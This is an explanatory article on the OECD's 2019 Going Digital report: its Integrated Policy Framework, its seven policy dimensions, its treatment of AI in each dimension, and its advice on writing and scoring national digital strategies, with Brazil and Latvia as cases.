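# The OECD's Going Digital report and Integrated Policy Framework (2019)

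## How the report was made and how the Framework is built

*Going Digital: Shaping Policies, Improving Lives* is a book-length report advising governments on the economic and social effects of digital technology, including artificial intelligence (AI). The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based body of mostly rich market democracies, published it on 11 March 2019 at the end of a two-year project. Its core is the Going Digital Integrated Policy Framework ("the Framework"), which sorts policies related to digital change into seven groups that the OECD wants governments to handle together.

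According to the OECD's *Members and partners* page, the organisation has 38 member countries, whose ambassadors sit on the Council that oversees its work. It mostly offers them statistics, comparisons and advice to use in making their own decisions. The Council also issues formal Recommendations to which governments can adhere, such as the 1980 guidelines on privacy and cross-border data flows. *Going Digital* has less formal standing than a Recommendation. A committee cleared it for publication in January 2019, and it committed no government to act, so its influence depends on whether officials find it useful.

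### The project

The project began in Berlin on 12 January 2017, at a conference that the OECD held jointly with Germany's G20 presidency. The Committee on Digital Economy Policy, chaired by the Korean vice-minister Wonki Min, led the work. Thirteen other committees took part, covering competition, consumers, tax, industry, financial markets, statistics, science, economic policy, education, employment and social affairs, insurance and pensions, public governance, and trade. No environment or health committee took part, although the Framework covers both subjects and Environment Directorate staff contributed.

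Molly Lesher, David Gierten and Angela Attrey of the OECD's staff drafted the report from contributions by nine directorates, and a steering group reviewed it. Besides the committees and the member countries, the steering group included four outside bodies: Business at OECD, the Trade Union Advisory Committee (TUAC), a civil society council, and the Internet Technical Advisory Committee, which represents the internet's engineers. Business and the unions have had a formal place at the OECD since its early days, while the other two gained theirs at a ministerial meeting in Seoul in 2008. The Framework's seven groups cover the subjects of most of the committees. That makes the Framework easier for a whole government to use, and probably helps to explain why it ranks none of the groups above the others.

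### Digital transformation and AI

The OECD distinguishes three terms that people often mix up. Digitisation converts analogue data and processes into a form that machines can read. Digitalisation is the use of digital technologies, data and interconnection in ways that create new activities or change existing ones. Digital transformation is the effect of both on the economy and society. A hospital that scans its paper records digitises them. If its doctors then use the records to treat patients by video, the hospital has digitalised part of its work, and the consequences for costs, nurses' jobs and patients' privacy are part of digital transformation. Nearly all the report's advice concerns digital transformation, which is why the report has chapters on jobs and trade as well as on broadband.

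The report defines AI as the ability of machines and systems "to acquire and apply knowledge". This includes a wide range of cognitive tasks, such as sensing, processing language, recognising patterns, learning, and making decisions and predictions. The definition doesn't specify a technique or a minimum level of ability, so it covers both film recommendations and driverless cars. The report's examples are from the late 2010s and include Netflix and Spotify recommendations, stock-trading algorithms, and systems that help doctors detect disease. It mentions robots that care for elderly people as a prospect for "someday". The OECD credits much of the recent progress in AI to machine learning, in which machines make decisions using probabilities derived from past experience.

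The report places AI within a "digital technology ecosystem" of seven parts. The other six are big data, cloud computing, 5G mobile networks, computing power, blockchain (a ledger that many computers hold in identical copies) and the Internet of Things (connected objects and machines with sensors). Sensors in a tractor or a thermostat produce data that machine learning needs, and networks carry it to wherever there is capacity to process it. Cloud providers rent out that capacity, so a firm pays for what it uses instead of buying servers. Learning algorithms then search the data for patterns. In one of the OECD's illustrations, a program in the cloud communicates with drones over 5G and spots a leaking pipeline in real time, which it could not do without the network, the processing power or the data.

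A government can therefore hardly have an AI policy without policies on networks and data. The OECD sees a tension over data. Many users can draw on the same data without using them up, which favours sharing, but some companies hold far more data than others, and these companies also tend to have the skills and machines to extract value from them. Data are also worth little until someone analyses them in a context where the answer matters, so volume is a poor guide to their value.

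### Seven "vectors"

Because technologies change quickly, a framework organised around individual technologies would soon be out of date. The project team therefore looked for general properties of digital change that apply across technologies. It called these properties vectors and described them in the OECD's *Vectors of Digital Transformation* (2019), which drew on national roundtables and a questionnaire to the 14 committees. The paper argues that most existing policies assume tangible products, fixed places, costly transactions and scarcity, and that digital change weakens each assumption.

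"Scale without mass" means that a firm can grow very large with few employees or buildings. "Panoramic scope" refers to the bundling of functions from formerly separate industries, as in a smartphone, so that one product falls under several regulators. Speed is a vector because markets now move faster than rule-making, so the OECD tends to prefer broad principles to detailed rules. Another vector is the growth of intangible capital, such as software and data, which fits badly with tax incentives designed for machinery. The "transformation of space" separates where value is created from where it is used, which complicates rules that depend on territory. "Empowerment of the edges" describes the shift of capability from the centre of a network to its users' devices. Platforms make transactions cheaper but concentrate control in their owners.

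Scale without mass shows how a vector leads to a policy problem. A carmaker has to build each additional car it sells, but serving another user over the internet, anywhere in the world, costs a software firm almost nothing. When Facebook bought the messaging service WhatsApp for USD 19 billion in 2014, WhatsApp had 300 million active users and 55 employees, or about 5.5 million users per employee. In 1970, the American telephone company AT&T connected 55 million households with nearly a million employees, or roughly 55 households per employee.

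A rule that gives a subsidy or an exemption to any firm with fewer than 100 employees would have covered WhatsApp just before its sale. The rule uses headcount as a proxy for economic weight, which no longer works. Taxes on profits have a similar weakness where they depend on a physical presence, since a firm can have millions of customers in a country and no office there. The implications for competition policy are less clear. Low costs of expansion and services that gain value as more people join can let the leader take most of a market, but AOL, AltaVista and MySpace all lost positions that had looked secure. The OECD advises governments to keep barriers to entry low and to adjust size-based thresholds, and it expects a debate about what should count as "small".

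The paper acknowledges that WhatsApp may be an extreme case. The staffing gap is smaller in its broader comparison. Alphabet, Facebook, Amazon and Apple together had 539,000 employees in 2016, a little under half the number at Detroit's three big carmakers in 1990. The gap in market value is far larger, at over USD 2 trillion for the technology companies against USD 36 billion for the carmakers, though 26 years of inflation account for some of it.

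### The seven dimensions

After the properties of digital change, the Framework covers what governments can do about it. Its diagram shows seven "policy dimensions" in a ring around a centre labelled "growth and well-being". The table lists the policy domains in each dimension, taken from the OECD's (2020) *Digital Economy Outlook*.

| Dimension | Policy domains |
|---|---|
| Access | Investment; communications infrastructures and services; competition; regional development |
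| Use | Digital government; investment; business dynamism; small and medium-sized firms; skills; digital security and privacy |
| Innovation | Entrepreneurship; small and medium-sized firms; competition; science and technology; digital government; sectoral policies and regulations |
| Jobs | Labour markets; skills; social protection; tax and benefit systems; regional development |
| Society | Social policies; skills; tax and benefit systems; environment; health care; digital government |
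| Trust | Digital risk management; small and medium-sized firms; privacy; digital security; consumer protection |
| Market openness | Trade; investment; financial markets; competition; taxation |

Skills, competition, investment, digital government and smaller firms each appear in three of the Framework's dimensions. A competition authority, for instance, uses the same powers to influence broadband prices, start-ups' chances of success and how open a market is to foreign sellers.

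This overlap is part of the OECD's case for treating the dimensions as interrelated. It argues that digital change blurs the borders between policy areas and makes trade-offs between objectives harder to navigate. The vectors paper gives the example of automated vehicles, which affect tax, environmental and labour policy as well as transport and town planning. In the executive summary of *Going Digital*, the OECD goes further and says that none of the policies can succeed on its own. The examples do not fully support this claim, since a country would surely gain something from cheaper broadband even if its labour law stayed the same. They do support the weaker claim that when each ministry acts alone, the gain will be smaller or will come with problems nobody planned for.

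The OECD separately lists issues that cut across many dimensions, calling them "transversal". The 2020 paper *Going Digital Integrated Policy Framework* gives skills, digital government, smaller firms and data as examples, and the *Digital Economy Outlook* adds gender. For skills, this mostly repeats what the table already shows, but it matters more for data, which has no entry of its own there. Rules on sharing data fall under access, rules on personal data under trust, and rules on sending data abroad under market openness. Three ministries could each write sensible rules that contradict one another, so the transversal list is a prompt to make somebody responsible for the whole set.

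An earlier version of the Framework had nine components instead of these seven dimensions. The slides of an undated OECD presentation, also called *Going Digital* and from some time after the Berlin launch, show them: strategy, digital government, use, innovation, well-being, trust, work, access and "framework policies". Four of the names stayed the same, and work became jobs. Well-being moved to the centre of the diagram as part of the aim, while the new society dimension took over much of its content. Strategy became a separate chapter on how to write and run a national plan. Digital government, for which the slides had only one policy domain and no example, now comes under use, innovation and society.

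"Framework policies" had been something of a catch-all, covering trade, tax, labour markets and consumer policy. The example on its slide was Austria's severance pay accounts, which workers carry from one job to the next, an odd fit for a heading that also included market openness. In the final version, labour markets moved to jobs, consumer policy moved to trust, and most of the rest became market openness. The later list is better because it no longer mixes the aim, the procedure and the policies. The OECD (2026) kept all seven dimensions in its latest edition.

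### A subsidy worked through

Suppose an economics ministry offers to pay half the price of AI tools for firms with fewer than 50 employees. The proposal starts in the Framework's use dimension, where the case for it looks good because the report finds that 33% of large firms carry out big data analysis, compared with only 11% of small ones. But price is only one obstacle. The OECD also lists lack of awareness, limited collateral and a shortage of people who can run the tools. It stresses that firms benefit from technology when they also invest in training and reorganisation, so a voucher for software alone may achieve little.

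Many such tools run in the cloud, so the ministry also has to consider access. The OECD's *Measuring the Digital Transformation*, the statistical companion to the report, found that on average only 20% of enterprises in member countries had broadband of 100 megabits per second or more in 2018. If the money goes to firms that already have fast lines, the others fall further behind, and some of the budget might do more good if spent on cables. Under innovation, the ministry has to decide whether to help firms buy finished products or help start-ups build new ones. It might also be propping up firms that would otherwise close, whereas the OECD wants lagging firms to catch up or leave the market easily.

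The labour ministry will want to know what happens to staff. Some employers will use the tools to produce more with the same people and others to manage with fewer, so the plan should include retraining and income support. Under society, one concern is that well-run firms in prosperous regions may apply first and widen existing divides. Another is who answers for a biased result if a firm uses the software to sort job applicants. Trust matters because small firms, which seldom have security expertise, would be passing their customers' data to an outside supplier.

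Market openness raises the most awkward choice. If foreign suppliers may take part, much of the public money could go to a few large cloud companies and add to the concentration that worries the OECD. Excluding foreign suppliers would create a trade barrier. The limit of 50 employees also fits poorly with scale without mass, since a firm of 40 people with worldwide sales would qualify for the subsidy just as a village accountant would.

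After this exercise the ministry knows which colleagues to invite and where they will disagree, but it still has to decide. Strict rules on customer data would protect privacy but slow adoption, and a ban on layoffs would protect workers but discourage employers. The Framework contains no weights for settling such conflicts and no order of priority among the dimensions. The OECD describes a "balancing act" that will come out differently from country to country, for cultural and other reasons. Two governments could both follow the Framework faithfully and reach opposite decisions on the subsidy. It is therefore a good checklist but offers little help in making decisions. This is not necessarily a fault, since fourteen committees would have struggled to agree on common weights, and elected governments have a better claim to set them.

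Statistics can partly inform the judgement. The companion report collects indicators of digital change and sets out an agenda for better ones. The Going Digital Toolkit, a public website, groups key indicators by the seven dimensions. Governments can use it to compare their country with others, download the data and look up policy guidance. A ministry could learn there that its country's small firms lag behind those in neighbouring countries in using digital tools, but it would still have to decide how much privacy or job security to give up in order to catch up.

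## What the report says about AI in each of the seven dimensions

*Going Digital* makes its claims about AI throughout the chapters on the dimensions, often a sentence at a time. It has no separate chapter on AI because the Framework sorts policies by purpose, not technology. The report's figures date from 2018 or earlier, before chatbots built on large language models reached the public, so they are best read as a record of what governments knew then.

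### Access

The access chapter covers AI mainly as a source of demand for networks. The OECD argues that many connected devices, including those that run on AI, will have to send huge amounts of data in real time. For example, it expected a driverless car to generate up to 4,000 gigabytes (GB) a day by 2020, about as much as 2,700 average internet users. The average mobile subscription in member countries used 3 GB a month.

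The forecast comes from a 2016 news item about remarks by the chief executive of Intel, a chipmaker with an interest in faster networks. It also concerns the data a car generates, much of which the car can process on board. It is weak evidence of future network traffic, but the OECD's advice does not depend on it. The OECD wants more investment in fibre, simpler permits for masts and cables, and efficient allocation of radio spectrum. Wireless devices also rely on fixed networks, which in 2016 carried about 60% of the data that smartphones and similar devices sent and received, through Wi-Fi or small low-power base stations. Only 7% of people in member countries had a fibre subscription at the end of 2017. Just 56% of rural households could get fixed broadband of at least 30 megabits per second, against more than 85% elsewhere, a gap that matters for uses such as driverless tractors.

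AI also needs data to learn from. The OECD describes access to data as a continuum, from data only the holder can use, through data shared with selected partners, to data anybody can use. No single level of access suits all data, since traffic flow figures carry less risk than records that identify a person. Sharing is also difficult because an organisation pays to collect and clean its data while much of the benefit goes to others. London's transport authority released its data anyway, and one estimate put the savings for passengers, road users, the city and the authority at up to GBP 130 million a year.

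The OECD recommends contracts for sharing data, rights for users to move their data to another provider, and open government data. It is wary of compulsory access, which could discourage firms from collecting data. This is sensible general data policy, but the OECD doesn't say which data AI developers lack. It mentions intellectual property as a limit on sharing without discussing whether developers may train AI on copyrighted books and pictures.

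### Use

Under use, the OECD says that combining AI with robotics, 3D printing and autonomous machines should allow more and more production processes to run automatically from design to delivery. In education, adaptive software uses AI to adjust its teaching to the individual learner. The OECD adds that such tools depend on the teacher, because pupils do better at solving problems on computers when their teachers are good at it themselves.

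The report gives no figure for how many firms used AI, so it provides no baseline for measuring how far AI has spread among firms since 2018. The OECD compares firms' use of twelve digital tools, from broadband and websites to radio tags, but AI is not among them. The nearest is big data analysis, in which small firms lagged far behind large ones. This is a poor substitute for a measure of AI use because the definition covers any technique for analysing large amounts of electronic data. A retailer could count without using machine learning. A small exporter that relied on translation software would be using AI but might analyse no data at all.

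The policy argument rests on a productivity puzzle. Productivity growth slowed in the decade or so before the report, even though digital tools had been spreading since the mid-1990s. The OECD thinks the main cause is slow diffusion rather than a lack of invention. As evidence, it compares the most productive 5% of firms in each industry with the rest between 2001 and 2013. The leaders kept improving while the others stagnated, and the gap was especially wide in information and communication services. The OECD suggests that economies may be at the start of a new technological wave, in which a few firms have learned what to do but nobody has yet written down the know-how for the others.

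If that is right, governments gain more by helping ordinary firms adopt AI than by backing the most advanced ones. The OECD favours training, especially for low-skilled workers. Its researchers found that training these workers benefits technology adoption twice as much as training high-skilled workers. However, they studied tools such as customer-management software and cloud computing, and the productivity data end in 2013, so applying these findings to AI is plausible but remains an assumption.

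### Innovation

According to the innovation chapter, AI start-ups attracted 12% of worldwide private equity investment in the first half of 2018, up from 3% in 2011, and the share was rising in all major economies. China had almost no venture capital investment in AI in 2015 but was the second-largest recipient by 2017.

These numbers show that investors had become much more interested in AI, but they are a rough measure of AI innovation. They leave out large companies' spending on their own research, even though the 2,000 companies that invest most in research and development owned 75% of the world's patents in information and communication technology in 2014. They also depend on which start-ups count as AI companies, and the OECD gives no definition or source alongside the 12% figure. China's rise within two years is a reason not to read much into the figures for any single half-year.

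The OECD sees finance as the main policy problem. A young software firm owns code and data, which a bank cannot easily value, or sell if the firm fails, and corporate tax systems often favour borrowing over selling shares. The OECD therefore wants a wider range of funding. It suggests options including peer-to-peer lending and loans from online platforms that judge a firm by its trading history. It also mentions initial coin offerings, in which a firm raises money by selling new digital tokens, but asks for more study of their risks.

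The OECD reports a large increase in purchases of start-ups in digital industries, with the top 1% of buyers accounting for about 70% of the value of deals in 2016. The prospect of a sale encourages people to found companies, but the sale can also remove a future competitor. The OECD is also concerned about basic research, which produced most of the technologies behind the current wave of digital innovation. Government spending on research and development in 2017 was 8% below its 2009 level in real terms.

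The OECD asks whether AI can create a patentable invention but does not answer the question. It suggests that the bodies responsible for intellectual property may need to review rules made in a largely analogue world. Firms may keep their machines' discoveries secret if the law accepts only human inventors, but if it also accepts machines, a company with enough computing power could claim patents across whole fields.

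The OECD is more definite about regulation, where it recommends regulatory "sandboxes", in which an authority lets a firm test a new product or business model under lighter rules while keeping safeguards for consumers. Authorities have set them up in finance, health, transport, energy and other sectors. A related approach is to prescribe a result and let firms decide how to achieve it, as Australia did in its guidelines for autonomous vehicles. Autonomous technology was already advancing outside the laboratory. In 2017 British researchers used autonomous machines to harvest about five tonnes of barley that no one had touched by hand.

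A sandbox makes some failures, such as a tractor leaving its field, easier to spot than others. The OECD also warns that lending and insurance could become discriminatory when firms use big data analysis to judge customers. A small trial might easily miss a model that turns down one group slightly too often, because regulators would need results from many applicants, probably over a long period, to notice the pattern.

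### Jobs

The OECD's jobs chapter discusses automation, robots and computers but never mentions AI by name. Its most relevant estimate for the debate on AI and work is that 14% of jobs face a high likelihood of automation over the next 10 to 20 years, and another 32% are likely to change significantly.

The figures come from *Automation, skills use and training* (2018), a working paper by Nedelkoska and Quintini. They used the Survey of Adult Skills, an OECD survey that asks adults what they do at work, to estimate how likely it was that machines could take over a job, based on its tasks. On average across the surveyed countries, 14% of jobs had a likelihood of at least 70%, which the paper counts as highly likely to be automated. Another 32% had a likelihood between 50% and 70%, which it counts as likely to change significantly.

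Estimates based on tasks can differ from estimates based on occupations because people with the same job title often do different work. If one bookkeeper types in invoices all day and another spends most of the week advising clients, an estimate for the whole occupation would give both the same score. An estimate based on tasks can put the first in the top band and the second well below it.

The thresholds are conventions, so a job at 71% and another at 69% fall into different bands even though they are practically alike. The 14% is not the share of jobs that Nedelkoska and Quintini expected to disappear, since some jobs above the line will survive and some below it will not. In one summary, the OECD says that nearly half of the labour force faces "a significant likelihood of automation". This is easy to misread, because for more than two-thirds of this group the prediction is that their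 tasks will change.

The estimate concerns what machines could technically do, and the OECD sees a large gap between that and what firms actually automate. An employer will compare the price of a machine with the wages it saves, and may lack the staff to run it. Laws, ethical norms and customers' preferences also affect the decision. Some patients, for example, will want a human nurse even if a robot can do the work. Robots may also save jobs in rich countries by making it less attractive to move production abroad. But people can lose their jobs without any single job being fully automated. For example, an employer may dismiss one of five clerks if a tool lets the other four do all the work.

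The risk varies between and within countries. Among the countries surveyed, Norway is at the low end and the Slovak Republic at the high end. Within countries, the safer regions tend to be urban, with more graduates and more service jobs. The OECD also cites research on the United States that found negative effects on employment and wages in the regions most exposed to robots, so the concern is based partly on observed effects as well as forecasts.

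More reassuringly, the OECD reports that employment in its member countries grew by about 38 million between 2006 and 2016, and that highly digital-intensive sectors contributed 16 million of these jobs, or four in ten. But these sectors are broad. They include all administrative and support services, so a cleaner who works for a facilities contractor counts as part of one. The figure shows that employment grew where digital technology was common, but not that the technology created the jobs.

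The forecast period, counted from 2018, ends between 2028 and 2038, so it is too early to judge the estimate, but its inputs are already dated. The survey data are from 2012 or 2015, and the judgement of what machines could do was made before language models could write text and software. The OECD expected high-skilled workers to gain most, because their skills complement technology or transfer easily to other jobs. That expectation now looks less secure for people who write or program for a living. Another of the OECD's sources supports this doubt, reporting that computers were already close to matching the reading skills that 62% of workers use every day.

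The main policy conclusion is a "massive training challenge". Firms train 73% of their high-skilled workers but only 40% of their low-skilled ones, who face the greater risk. The OECD reports that workers in almost all occupations could move to another job after six months of retraining or less, but many would have to accept a large pay cut or waste skills they already have. If such moves are excluded, low-skilled workers have few options even after a year of training, and options are rare for high-skilled workers too.

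This finding weakens the case for relying on training alone. The OECD also wants job-search help, adequate unemployment benefits and perhaps a temporary wage supplement for displaced workers who quickly take a lower-paid job. It is sceptical of an unconditional basic income, which would require higher taxes and cuts in existing benefits and would leave some disadvantaged people worse off. Member countries spent an average of only 0.13% of GDP on training unemployed people and workers at risk of losing their jobs. The OECD calls this low but does not settle how governments, employers and workers should share the extra cost of raising it.

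### Society

The OECD discusses AI most directly in the society chapter. It mentions home assistants such as Alexa and Siri and the hope that AI might ease the loneliness of elderly people. It also reports that more than twice as many young men as young women in the European Union have learned to program, and worries that biases could result if only programmers shape AI.

A one-page box sets out the dangers. Some systems are "black boxes", so complex that even their designers cannot understand them. Some change their behaviour over time in unforeseen ways. A result may appear only under specific conditions, which makes it hard to reproduce. Increasingly autonomous products also raise new safety problems. These problems make it difficult to hold anyone to account. If a court uses a program to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, the defendant can hardly challenge a wrong estimate when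 nobody can explain or repeat the calculation.

The OECD itself uses the recidivism example to discuss bias. A machine learning system reproduces the prejudices in its training data, including racial and gender stereotypes. The OECD also sees conflicts between desirable aims. Designers often have to trade accuracy against transparency, and accurate systems need vast amounts of representative data, which is at odds with data protection. Driverless cars may make roads safer, but somebody has to decide who is liable after a crash and whom a car should "save" when it cannot avoid killing someone.

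The box is a good list of problems but contains little evidence. The OECD gives no figures on how often such systems fail or whom they harm, and for most points it cites a book of its own that had not yet been published. Its policy proposal is equally general. It wants as many countries as possible to agree on high-level principles, and it had created a group of experts in July 2018 to prepare them. It does not say whether a ministry should require tests before a court or a hospital buys an AI system.

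### Trust and market openness

The OECD's executive summary does not mention AI under trust or market openness. On trust, it reports that almost 30% of internet users withhold personal information from social networks because of security or privacy concerns, and that only 17% of people who use platforms such as home-sharing sites read the terms and conditions in full. The OECD wants people and organisations to manage such risks better and governments to adopt national privacy strategies.

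This may not be enough, because AI can often infer sensitive facts from other data, as the OECD notes in a box on AI in the society chapter. A woman who never tells a shop that she is pregnant may still reveal it through her purchases. Withholding information and reading the terms then protect her less than she thinks. The OECD also fears that connected sensors in streets and workplaces could make people feel watched and so less free. It discusses these problems under society, though they are problems of trust.

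For market openness, the link with AI is mostly indirect. Firms in highly digital-intensive sectors charged mark-ups 55% higher than other firms did, and the OECD recommends lower barriers to trade and investment, along with attention to growing concentration. The report also observes that some countries restrict the transfer of data abroad or require firms to store it locally. Such rules can protect privacy, but they also limit the data foreign developers can use to train AI. A government that follows the advice on openness may therefore have to reconsider its privacy rules, and vice versa.

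### What is missing, and the AI Principles

The box covers AI safety and accountability, and says that AI systems can change their own behaviour in unforeseen ways. But the OECD does not consider a loss of human control, in which people could no longer correct or stop a system, and it does not discuss deliberate misuse by criminals or hostile states. It observes that much of the debate at the time focused on accidental effects, such as bias, and the report has the same focus.

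The OECD took up part of the unfinished work almost at once. The expert group met from September 2018 to February 2019, and its debates inspired the OECD's *Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which contains the OECD AI Principles. The committee that had led the Going Digital project proposed the Recommendation, and the Council adopted it on 22 May 2019, ten weeks after *Going Digital* was published. It was the first intergovernmental standard on AI, and all OECD members and several partner countries adopted it.

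The box refers to the OECD's book *Artificial Intelligence in Society*, which also appeared in 2019. The main policy questions in the book include accountability, security and safety, alongside jobs and privacy. The OECD stresses the need for "robust, safe, secure and transparent AI systems" with clear ways of holding someone accountable for the results. The two publications share material because work for the book contributed to *Going Digital* before the book was published.

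## How the report tells governments to write and run a digital strategy

A ministry that subsidises AI tools also affects jobs, privacy and trade, which are usually the responsibility of other ministries. The OECD therefore recommends a digital transformation strategy, a national plan that co-ordinates all these policies. Almost every member country had a digital strategy by 2019, but the OECD found that most were narrow and only a few countries explicitly promoted joint policymaking across government. Governments named co-ordination as one of their main difficulties. The OECD advises them to decide how the strategy will be governed, state a vision, assess trends and existing policies, write the strategy and then carry it out.

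### Who leads

The OECD advises governments to put someone in charge before drafting starts. It distinguishes strategic co-ordination, which covers setting priorities and drafting the plan, from operational co-ordination during implementation. A group of officials from the ministries and agencies involved, such as chief digital officers, usually handles the operational work. By the end of this step, each body should know its responsibilities and have a contact person.

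The OECD describes two ways to organise the strategic work. In some countries the head of government takes responsibility, and a co-ordination office drafts the strategy, consults outside groups and evaluates the results. Mexico and the Slovak Republic did this in 2019, while Brazil, Chile, Estonia, Korea and Luxembourg left more to ministers. Other countries give the work to a lead ministry. Belgium, China, Japan, Poland, Portugal and Slovenia had ministries solely for digital affairs. Elsewhere the lead ministry had other duties, or several ministries shared the work.

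*Going Digital* recommends neither arrangement, because countries' institutions differ. Two of its drafters, Gierten and Lesher, later took a firmer view in *Assessing National Digital Strategies and their governance* (2022). They argue that whoever leads needs political clout and a clear mandate, and consider a head of government's office or a digital ministry more promising than a ministry with other main concerns. A head of government's office has the authority to bring ministries together but depends on them for expertise. A digital ministry has more expertise of its own but may have to negotiate with ministries of equal rank.

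Governments have moved in this direction. In the 38 countries that the OECD's *Digital priorities, policies and governance* (2024) covers, 42% developed their digital strategy above ministerial level in 2023, up from 12% in 2016. The share that used a digital ministry or similar body rose from 24% to 47%. Of the 16 countries that develop the strategy above ministerial level, nine leave its co-ordination to a digital ministry or similar body.

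The arrangements also change often. In Japan, a digital ministry was in charge according to the 2019 report, an office above the ministries in 2021, and a digital ministry or body again in 2023. Some of these changes may only reflect differences in how officials filled in the questionnaires.

### From a vision to a written plan

The vision sets out what a country wants from digital change, such as better health care or more inclusive growth. The lead office has to check it against other plans so that the strategy's priorities don't contradict them. These include broader plans, such as a national development plan or the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, plans in related areas such as jobs and innovation, and narrower plans such as one for broadband. Without this check, a government might promise video consultations to rural patients while planning to connect cities to broadband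 first.

For the assessment, officials compare the country's figures with those of other countries, for example in the Going Digital Toolkit, to find weaknesses and choose priorities. They also evaluate existing policies for gaps and contradictions, which helps them set objectives. Governments risk favouring whatever is easy to measure, and the OECD itself thinks national statistics probably miss many of the benefits of digital technology for well-being.

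The lead office then drafts the strategy with other ministries, regional and local authorities, businesses, unions, civil society and technical experts. The OECD argues that officials cannot foresee every problem, and that people who help to shape a policy are more likely to support it. But negotiating with so many groups takes time, and some participants have much more power and information than others. Gierten and Lesher found that over two-thirds of countries consulted outside groups in 2019, but most of the standing groups that co-ordinate the work contained only government officials. A union could therefore comment on a draft but have no say when officials later change the plan.

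### Money and targets

The government needs an action plan to carry out the strategy. For each measure, the plan should give the body responsible, a deadline, a measurable target and, if the measure costs money, the amount and its source. Measures that others depend on should come first. The OECD warns that a well-supported strategy can still fail if its objectives are unrealistic, the administration lacks capacity or rigid institutions keep money from going where it is needed.

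Some countries give the strategy its own budget, while others rely on the ministries' existing budget lines. In rare cases the co-ordinating body has money to add to what ministries spend. The OECD sees such a fund as a way to reward co-operation, citing its review *Going Digital in Sweden*. Gierten and Lesher warn that when ministries pay for everything themselves, they may relabel old spending or provide nothing.

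In 2023, 45% of countries had a dedicated budget for their digital strategy, 8% had repurposed existing money and 47% had allocated none. The OECD reports budgets ranging from USD 1.2 million in Portugal to more than USD 20 billion in Spain, where the figure included European Union recovery funds. These amounts are hard to compare because some governments count every measure in the strategy and others count only a small central fund.

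Targets have become more common. Two-thirds of countries set measurable targets in 2019, and 89% used quantitative ones in 2023. But a government that meets its target for broadband connections doesn't know how many households would have been connected without the programme. In 2023, 78% of countries also assessed whether their strategy might affect broader aims such as economic growth.

### Where an AI strategy fits

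The advice on strategies mentions AI only in a box, which suggests that governments should use algorithms, AI and automation to redesign their own processes, services and policies. The advice does not explain how to write a national AI strategy. The final chapter, on the future agenda, lists AI and blockchain as subjects for the project's second phase in 2019–20. Several of the chapter's open questions also bear on AI, including whether data give companies market power, whether privacy rules cover facts that software infers about a person, and how to counter disinformation. The OECD notes that better techniques for altering photographs, audio and video could make disinformation worse.

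Gierten and Lesher treat an AI strategy as one of several narrower plans, like those for broadband or digital security, that the national digital strategy should co-ordinate. For example, a science ministry could write the AI strategy, and the digital strategy would link it to retraining and data protection. Without that link, the ministry might promise developers hospital records that privacy law does not allow hospitals to share.

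In practice, governments mention AI mainly in innovation policy. In 2023 the OECD collected descriptions of almost 1,200 digital policies from 46 countries. AI was the most frequently mentioned emerging technology, appearing more than twice as often as 5G. There were about four mentions for every five innovation policies, but only one for every 25 access policies and none under market openness. Word counts are a crude measure, since a rule on cross-border data can affect AI developers without naming AI. Still, they suggest that many governments had not yet connected AI with trade and competition policy.

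### Brazil and Latvia

The OECD has used the Framework to review countries' policies. *Policies for digital transformation* (2020), the concluding chapter of the OECD's review of Brazil, makes recommendations only on access, use, trust and innovation, the four dimensions that the Brazilian authorities had chosen as priorities. This fits poorly with the OECD's position that a country needs all seven.

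Brazil already had much of the recommended structure. In March 2018 it adopted a national strategy, E-Digital, and created a committee of ministries to co-ordinate it, later chaired by the presidency's Government Secretariat. The OECD found that the chair gave the committee political weight and that the committee had helped to co-ordinate programmes. But the legal effect of the committee's decisions was unclear. They were made by simple majority and did not seem to bind ministries that voted against them. Their effect on ministries without a seat was even more doubtful. There was also no set procedure for turning a decision into a government proposal.

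Another weakness of E-Digital was that the budget law provided no money specifically for it. The strategy did not seem to have moved resources into new programmes. Most of its initiatives changed regulations or used money that ministries already had. Of the federal spending on information and communication technology planned for 2019, 73% was for running the administration and only 27% for policy programmes.

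The OECD suggested that the presidency should introduce a bill after a committee decision, perhaps within a fixed period, and that the committee might need more than a simple majority to decide. It also called for adequate funding. In 2021, Gierten and Lesher listed Brazil among the countries where a ministry or body not dedicated to digital affairs led the digital strategy. By 2023, a dedicated digital ministry or body led the development of Brazil's strategy, and the presidency co-ordinated it.

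The new arrangement is closer to their advice, but it isn't evidence that the committee's decisions became binding or that the strategy received more money. Brazil may also have made the change for other reasons. The review's findings are a useful correction to the debate over who should lead, because Brazil's committee was chaired from the presidency and still lacked the power to make ministries act.

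Latvia's ministry for environmental protection and regional development invited the OECD to carry out the country's review and helped fund it, according to *Going Digital in Latvia* by Spiezia, Cass-Beggs and colleagues. The OECD (2021) published the results on 10 February. That July, the Latvian cabinet adopted an overarching digital strategy for 2021–2027, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *Latvia*. The same ministry wrote the strategy, and Digital Watch's *Latvia’s Digital Transformation Guidelines for 2021-2027* describes its goals and action plans in five areas. The ministry probably used the review, but the timing alone cannot show which measures the review changed.

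Latvia did not take this approach in all its plans. Sustainable Governance Indicators' *Key Challenges*, an independent assessment, criticises the country's separate 2023–2027 plan to modernise public administration for its limited scope and for neglecting a whole-of-government approach.

### Scoring the strategies

The OECD also uses the Framework to score national strategies. Gierten and Lesher built the indicator for this from the 38 policy domains in the Framework's seven dimensions. They first identified each country's main digital strategy and the narrower plans linked to it. They then collected the text of the policy measures and had the country verify it. A measure counts only if it commits the government to new action or to improving or extending an existing policy, and it can count in only one domain.

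A domain with at least one measure earns one point, and additional measures add nothing. The score for each dimension is the share of its domains that earn a point. For example, access has four domains, so a strategy with measures on investment, infrastructure and regional development but none on competition scores 75%.

In the first round, the OECD scored 26 countries in 2021. Access had the highest average score, and jobs and market openness had the lowest. No strategy covered all 38 domains. Results were similar when the OECD scored 27 countries in 2023, although many of the revised strategies had improved on trust and market openness. The table shows how many strategies have a measure in the most and least covered domains of each dimension.

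| Dimension | Most covered, 2023 | Least covered, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Investment, infrastructure and regional development (23 each) | Competition (9) |
| Use | Digital government (27) | Privacy (14) |
| Innovation | Digital government (24) | Competition (4) |
| Jobs | Skills (26) | Tax and benefits (6) |
| Society | Skills (25) | Tax and benefits (4) |
| Trust | Digital security (27) | Consumer protection (10) |
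| Market openness | Investment (19) | Competition (7) |

The jobs figures are the most worrying. Nearly every strategy promised to improve workers' skills, but only nine included a measure on social protection, although *Going Digital* had called for income support as well as retraining. Some governments may provide that support through ordinary labour laws not mentioned in the digital strategy. In that case, the low number shows that the government's plans aren't connected, and workers may be no worse protected.

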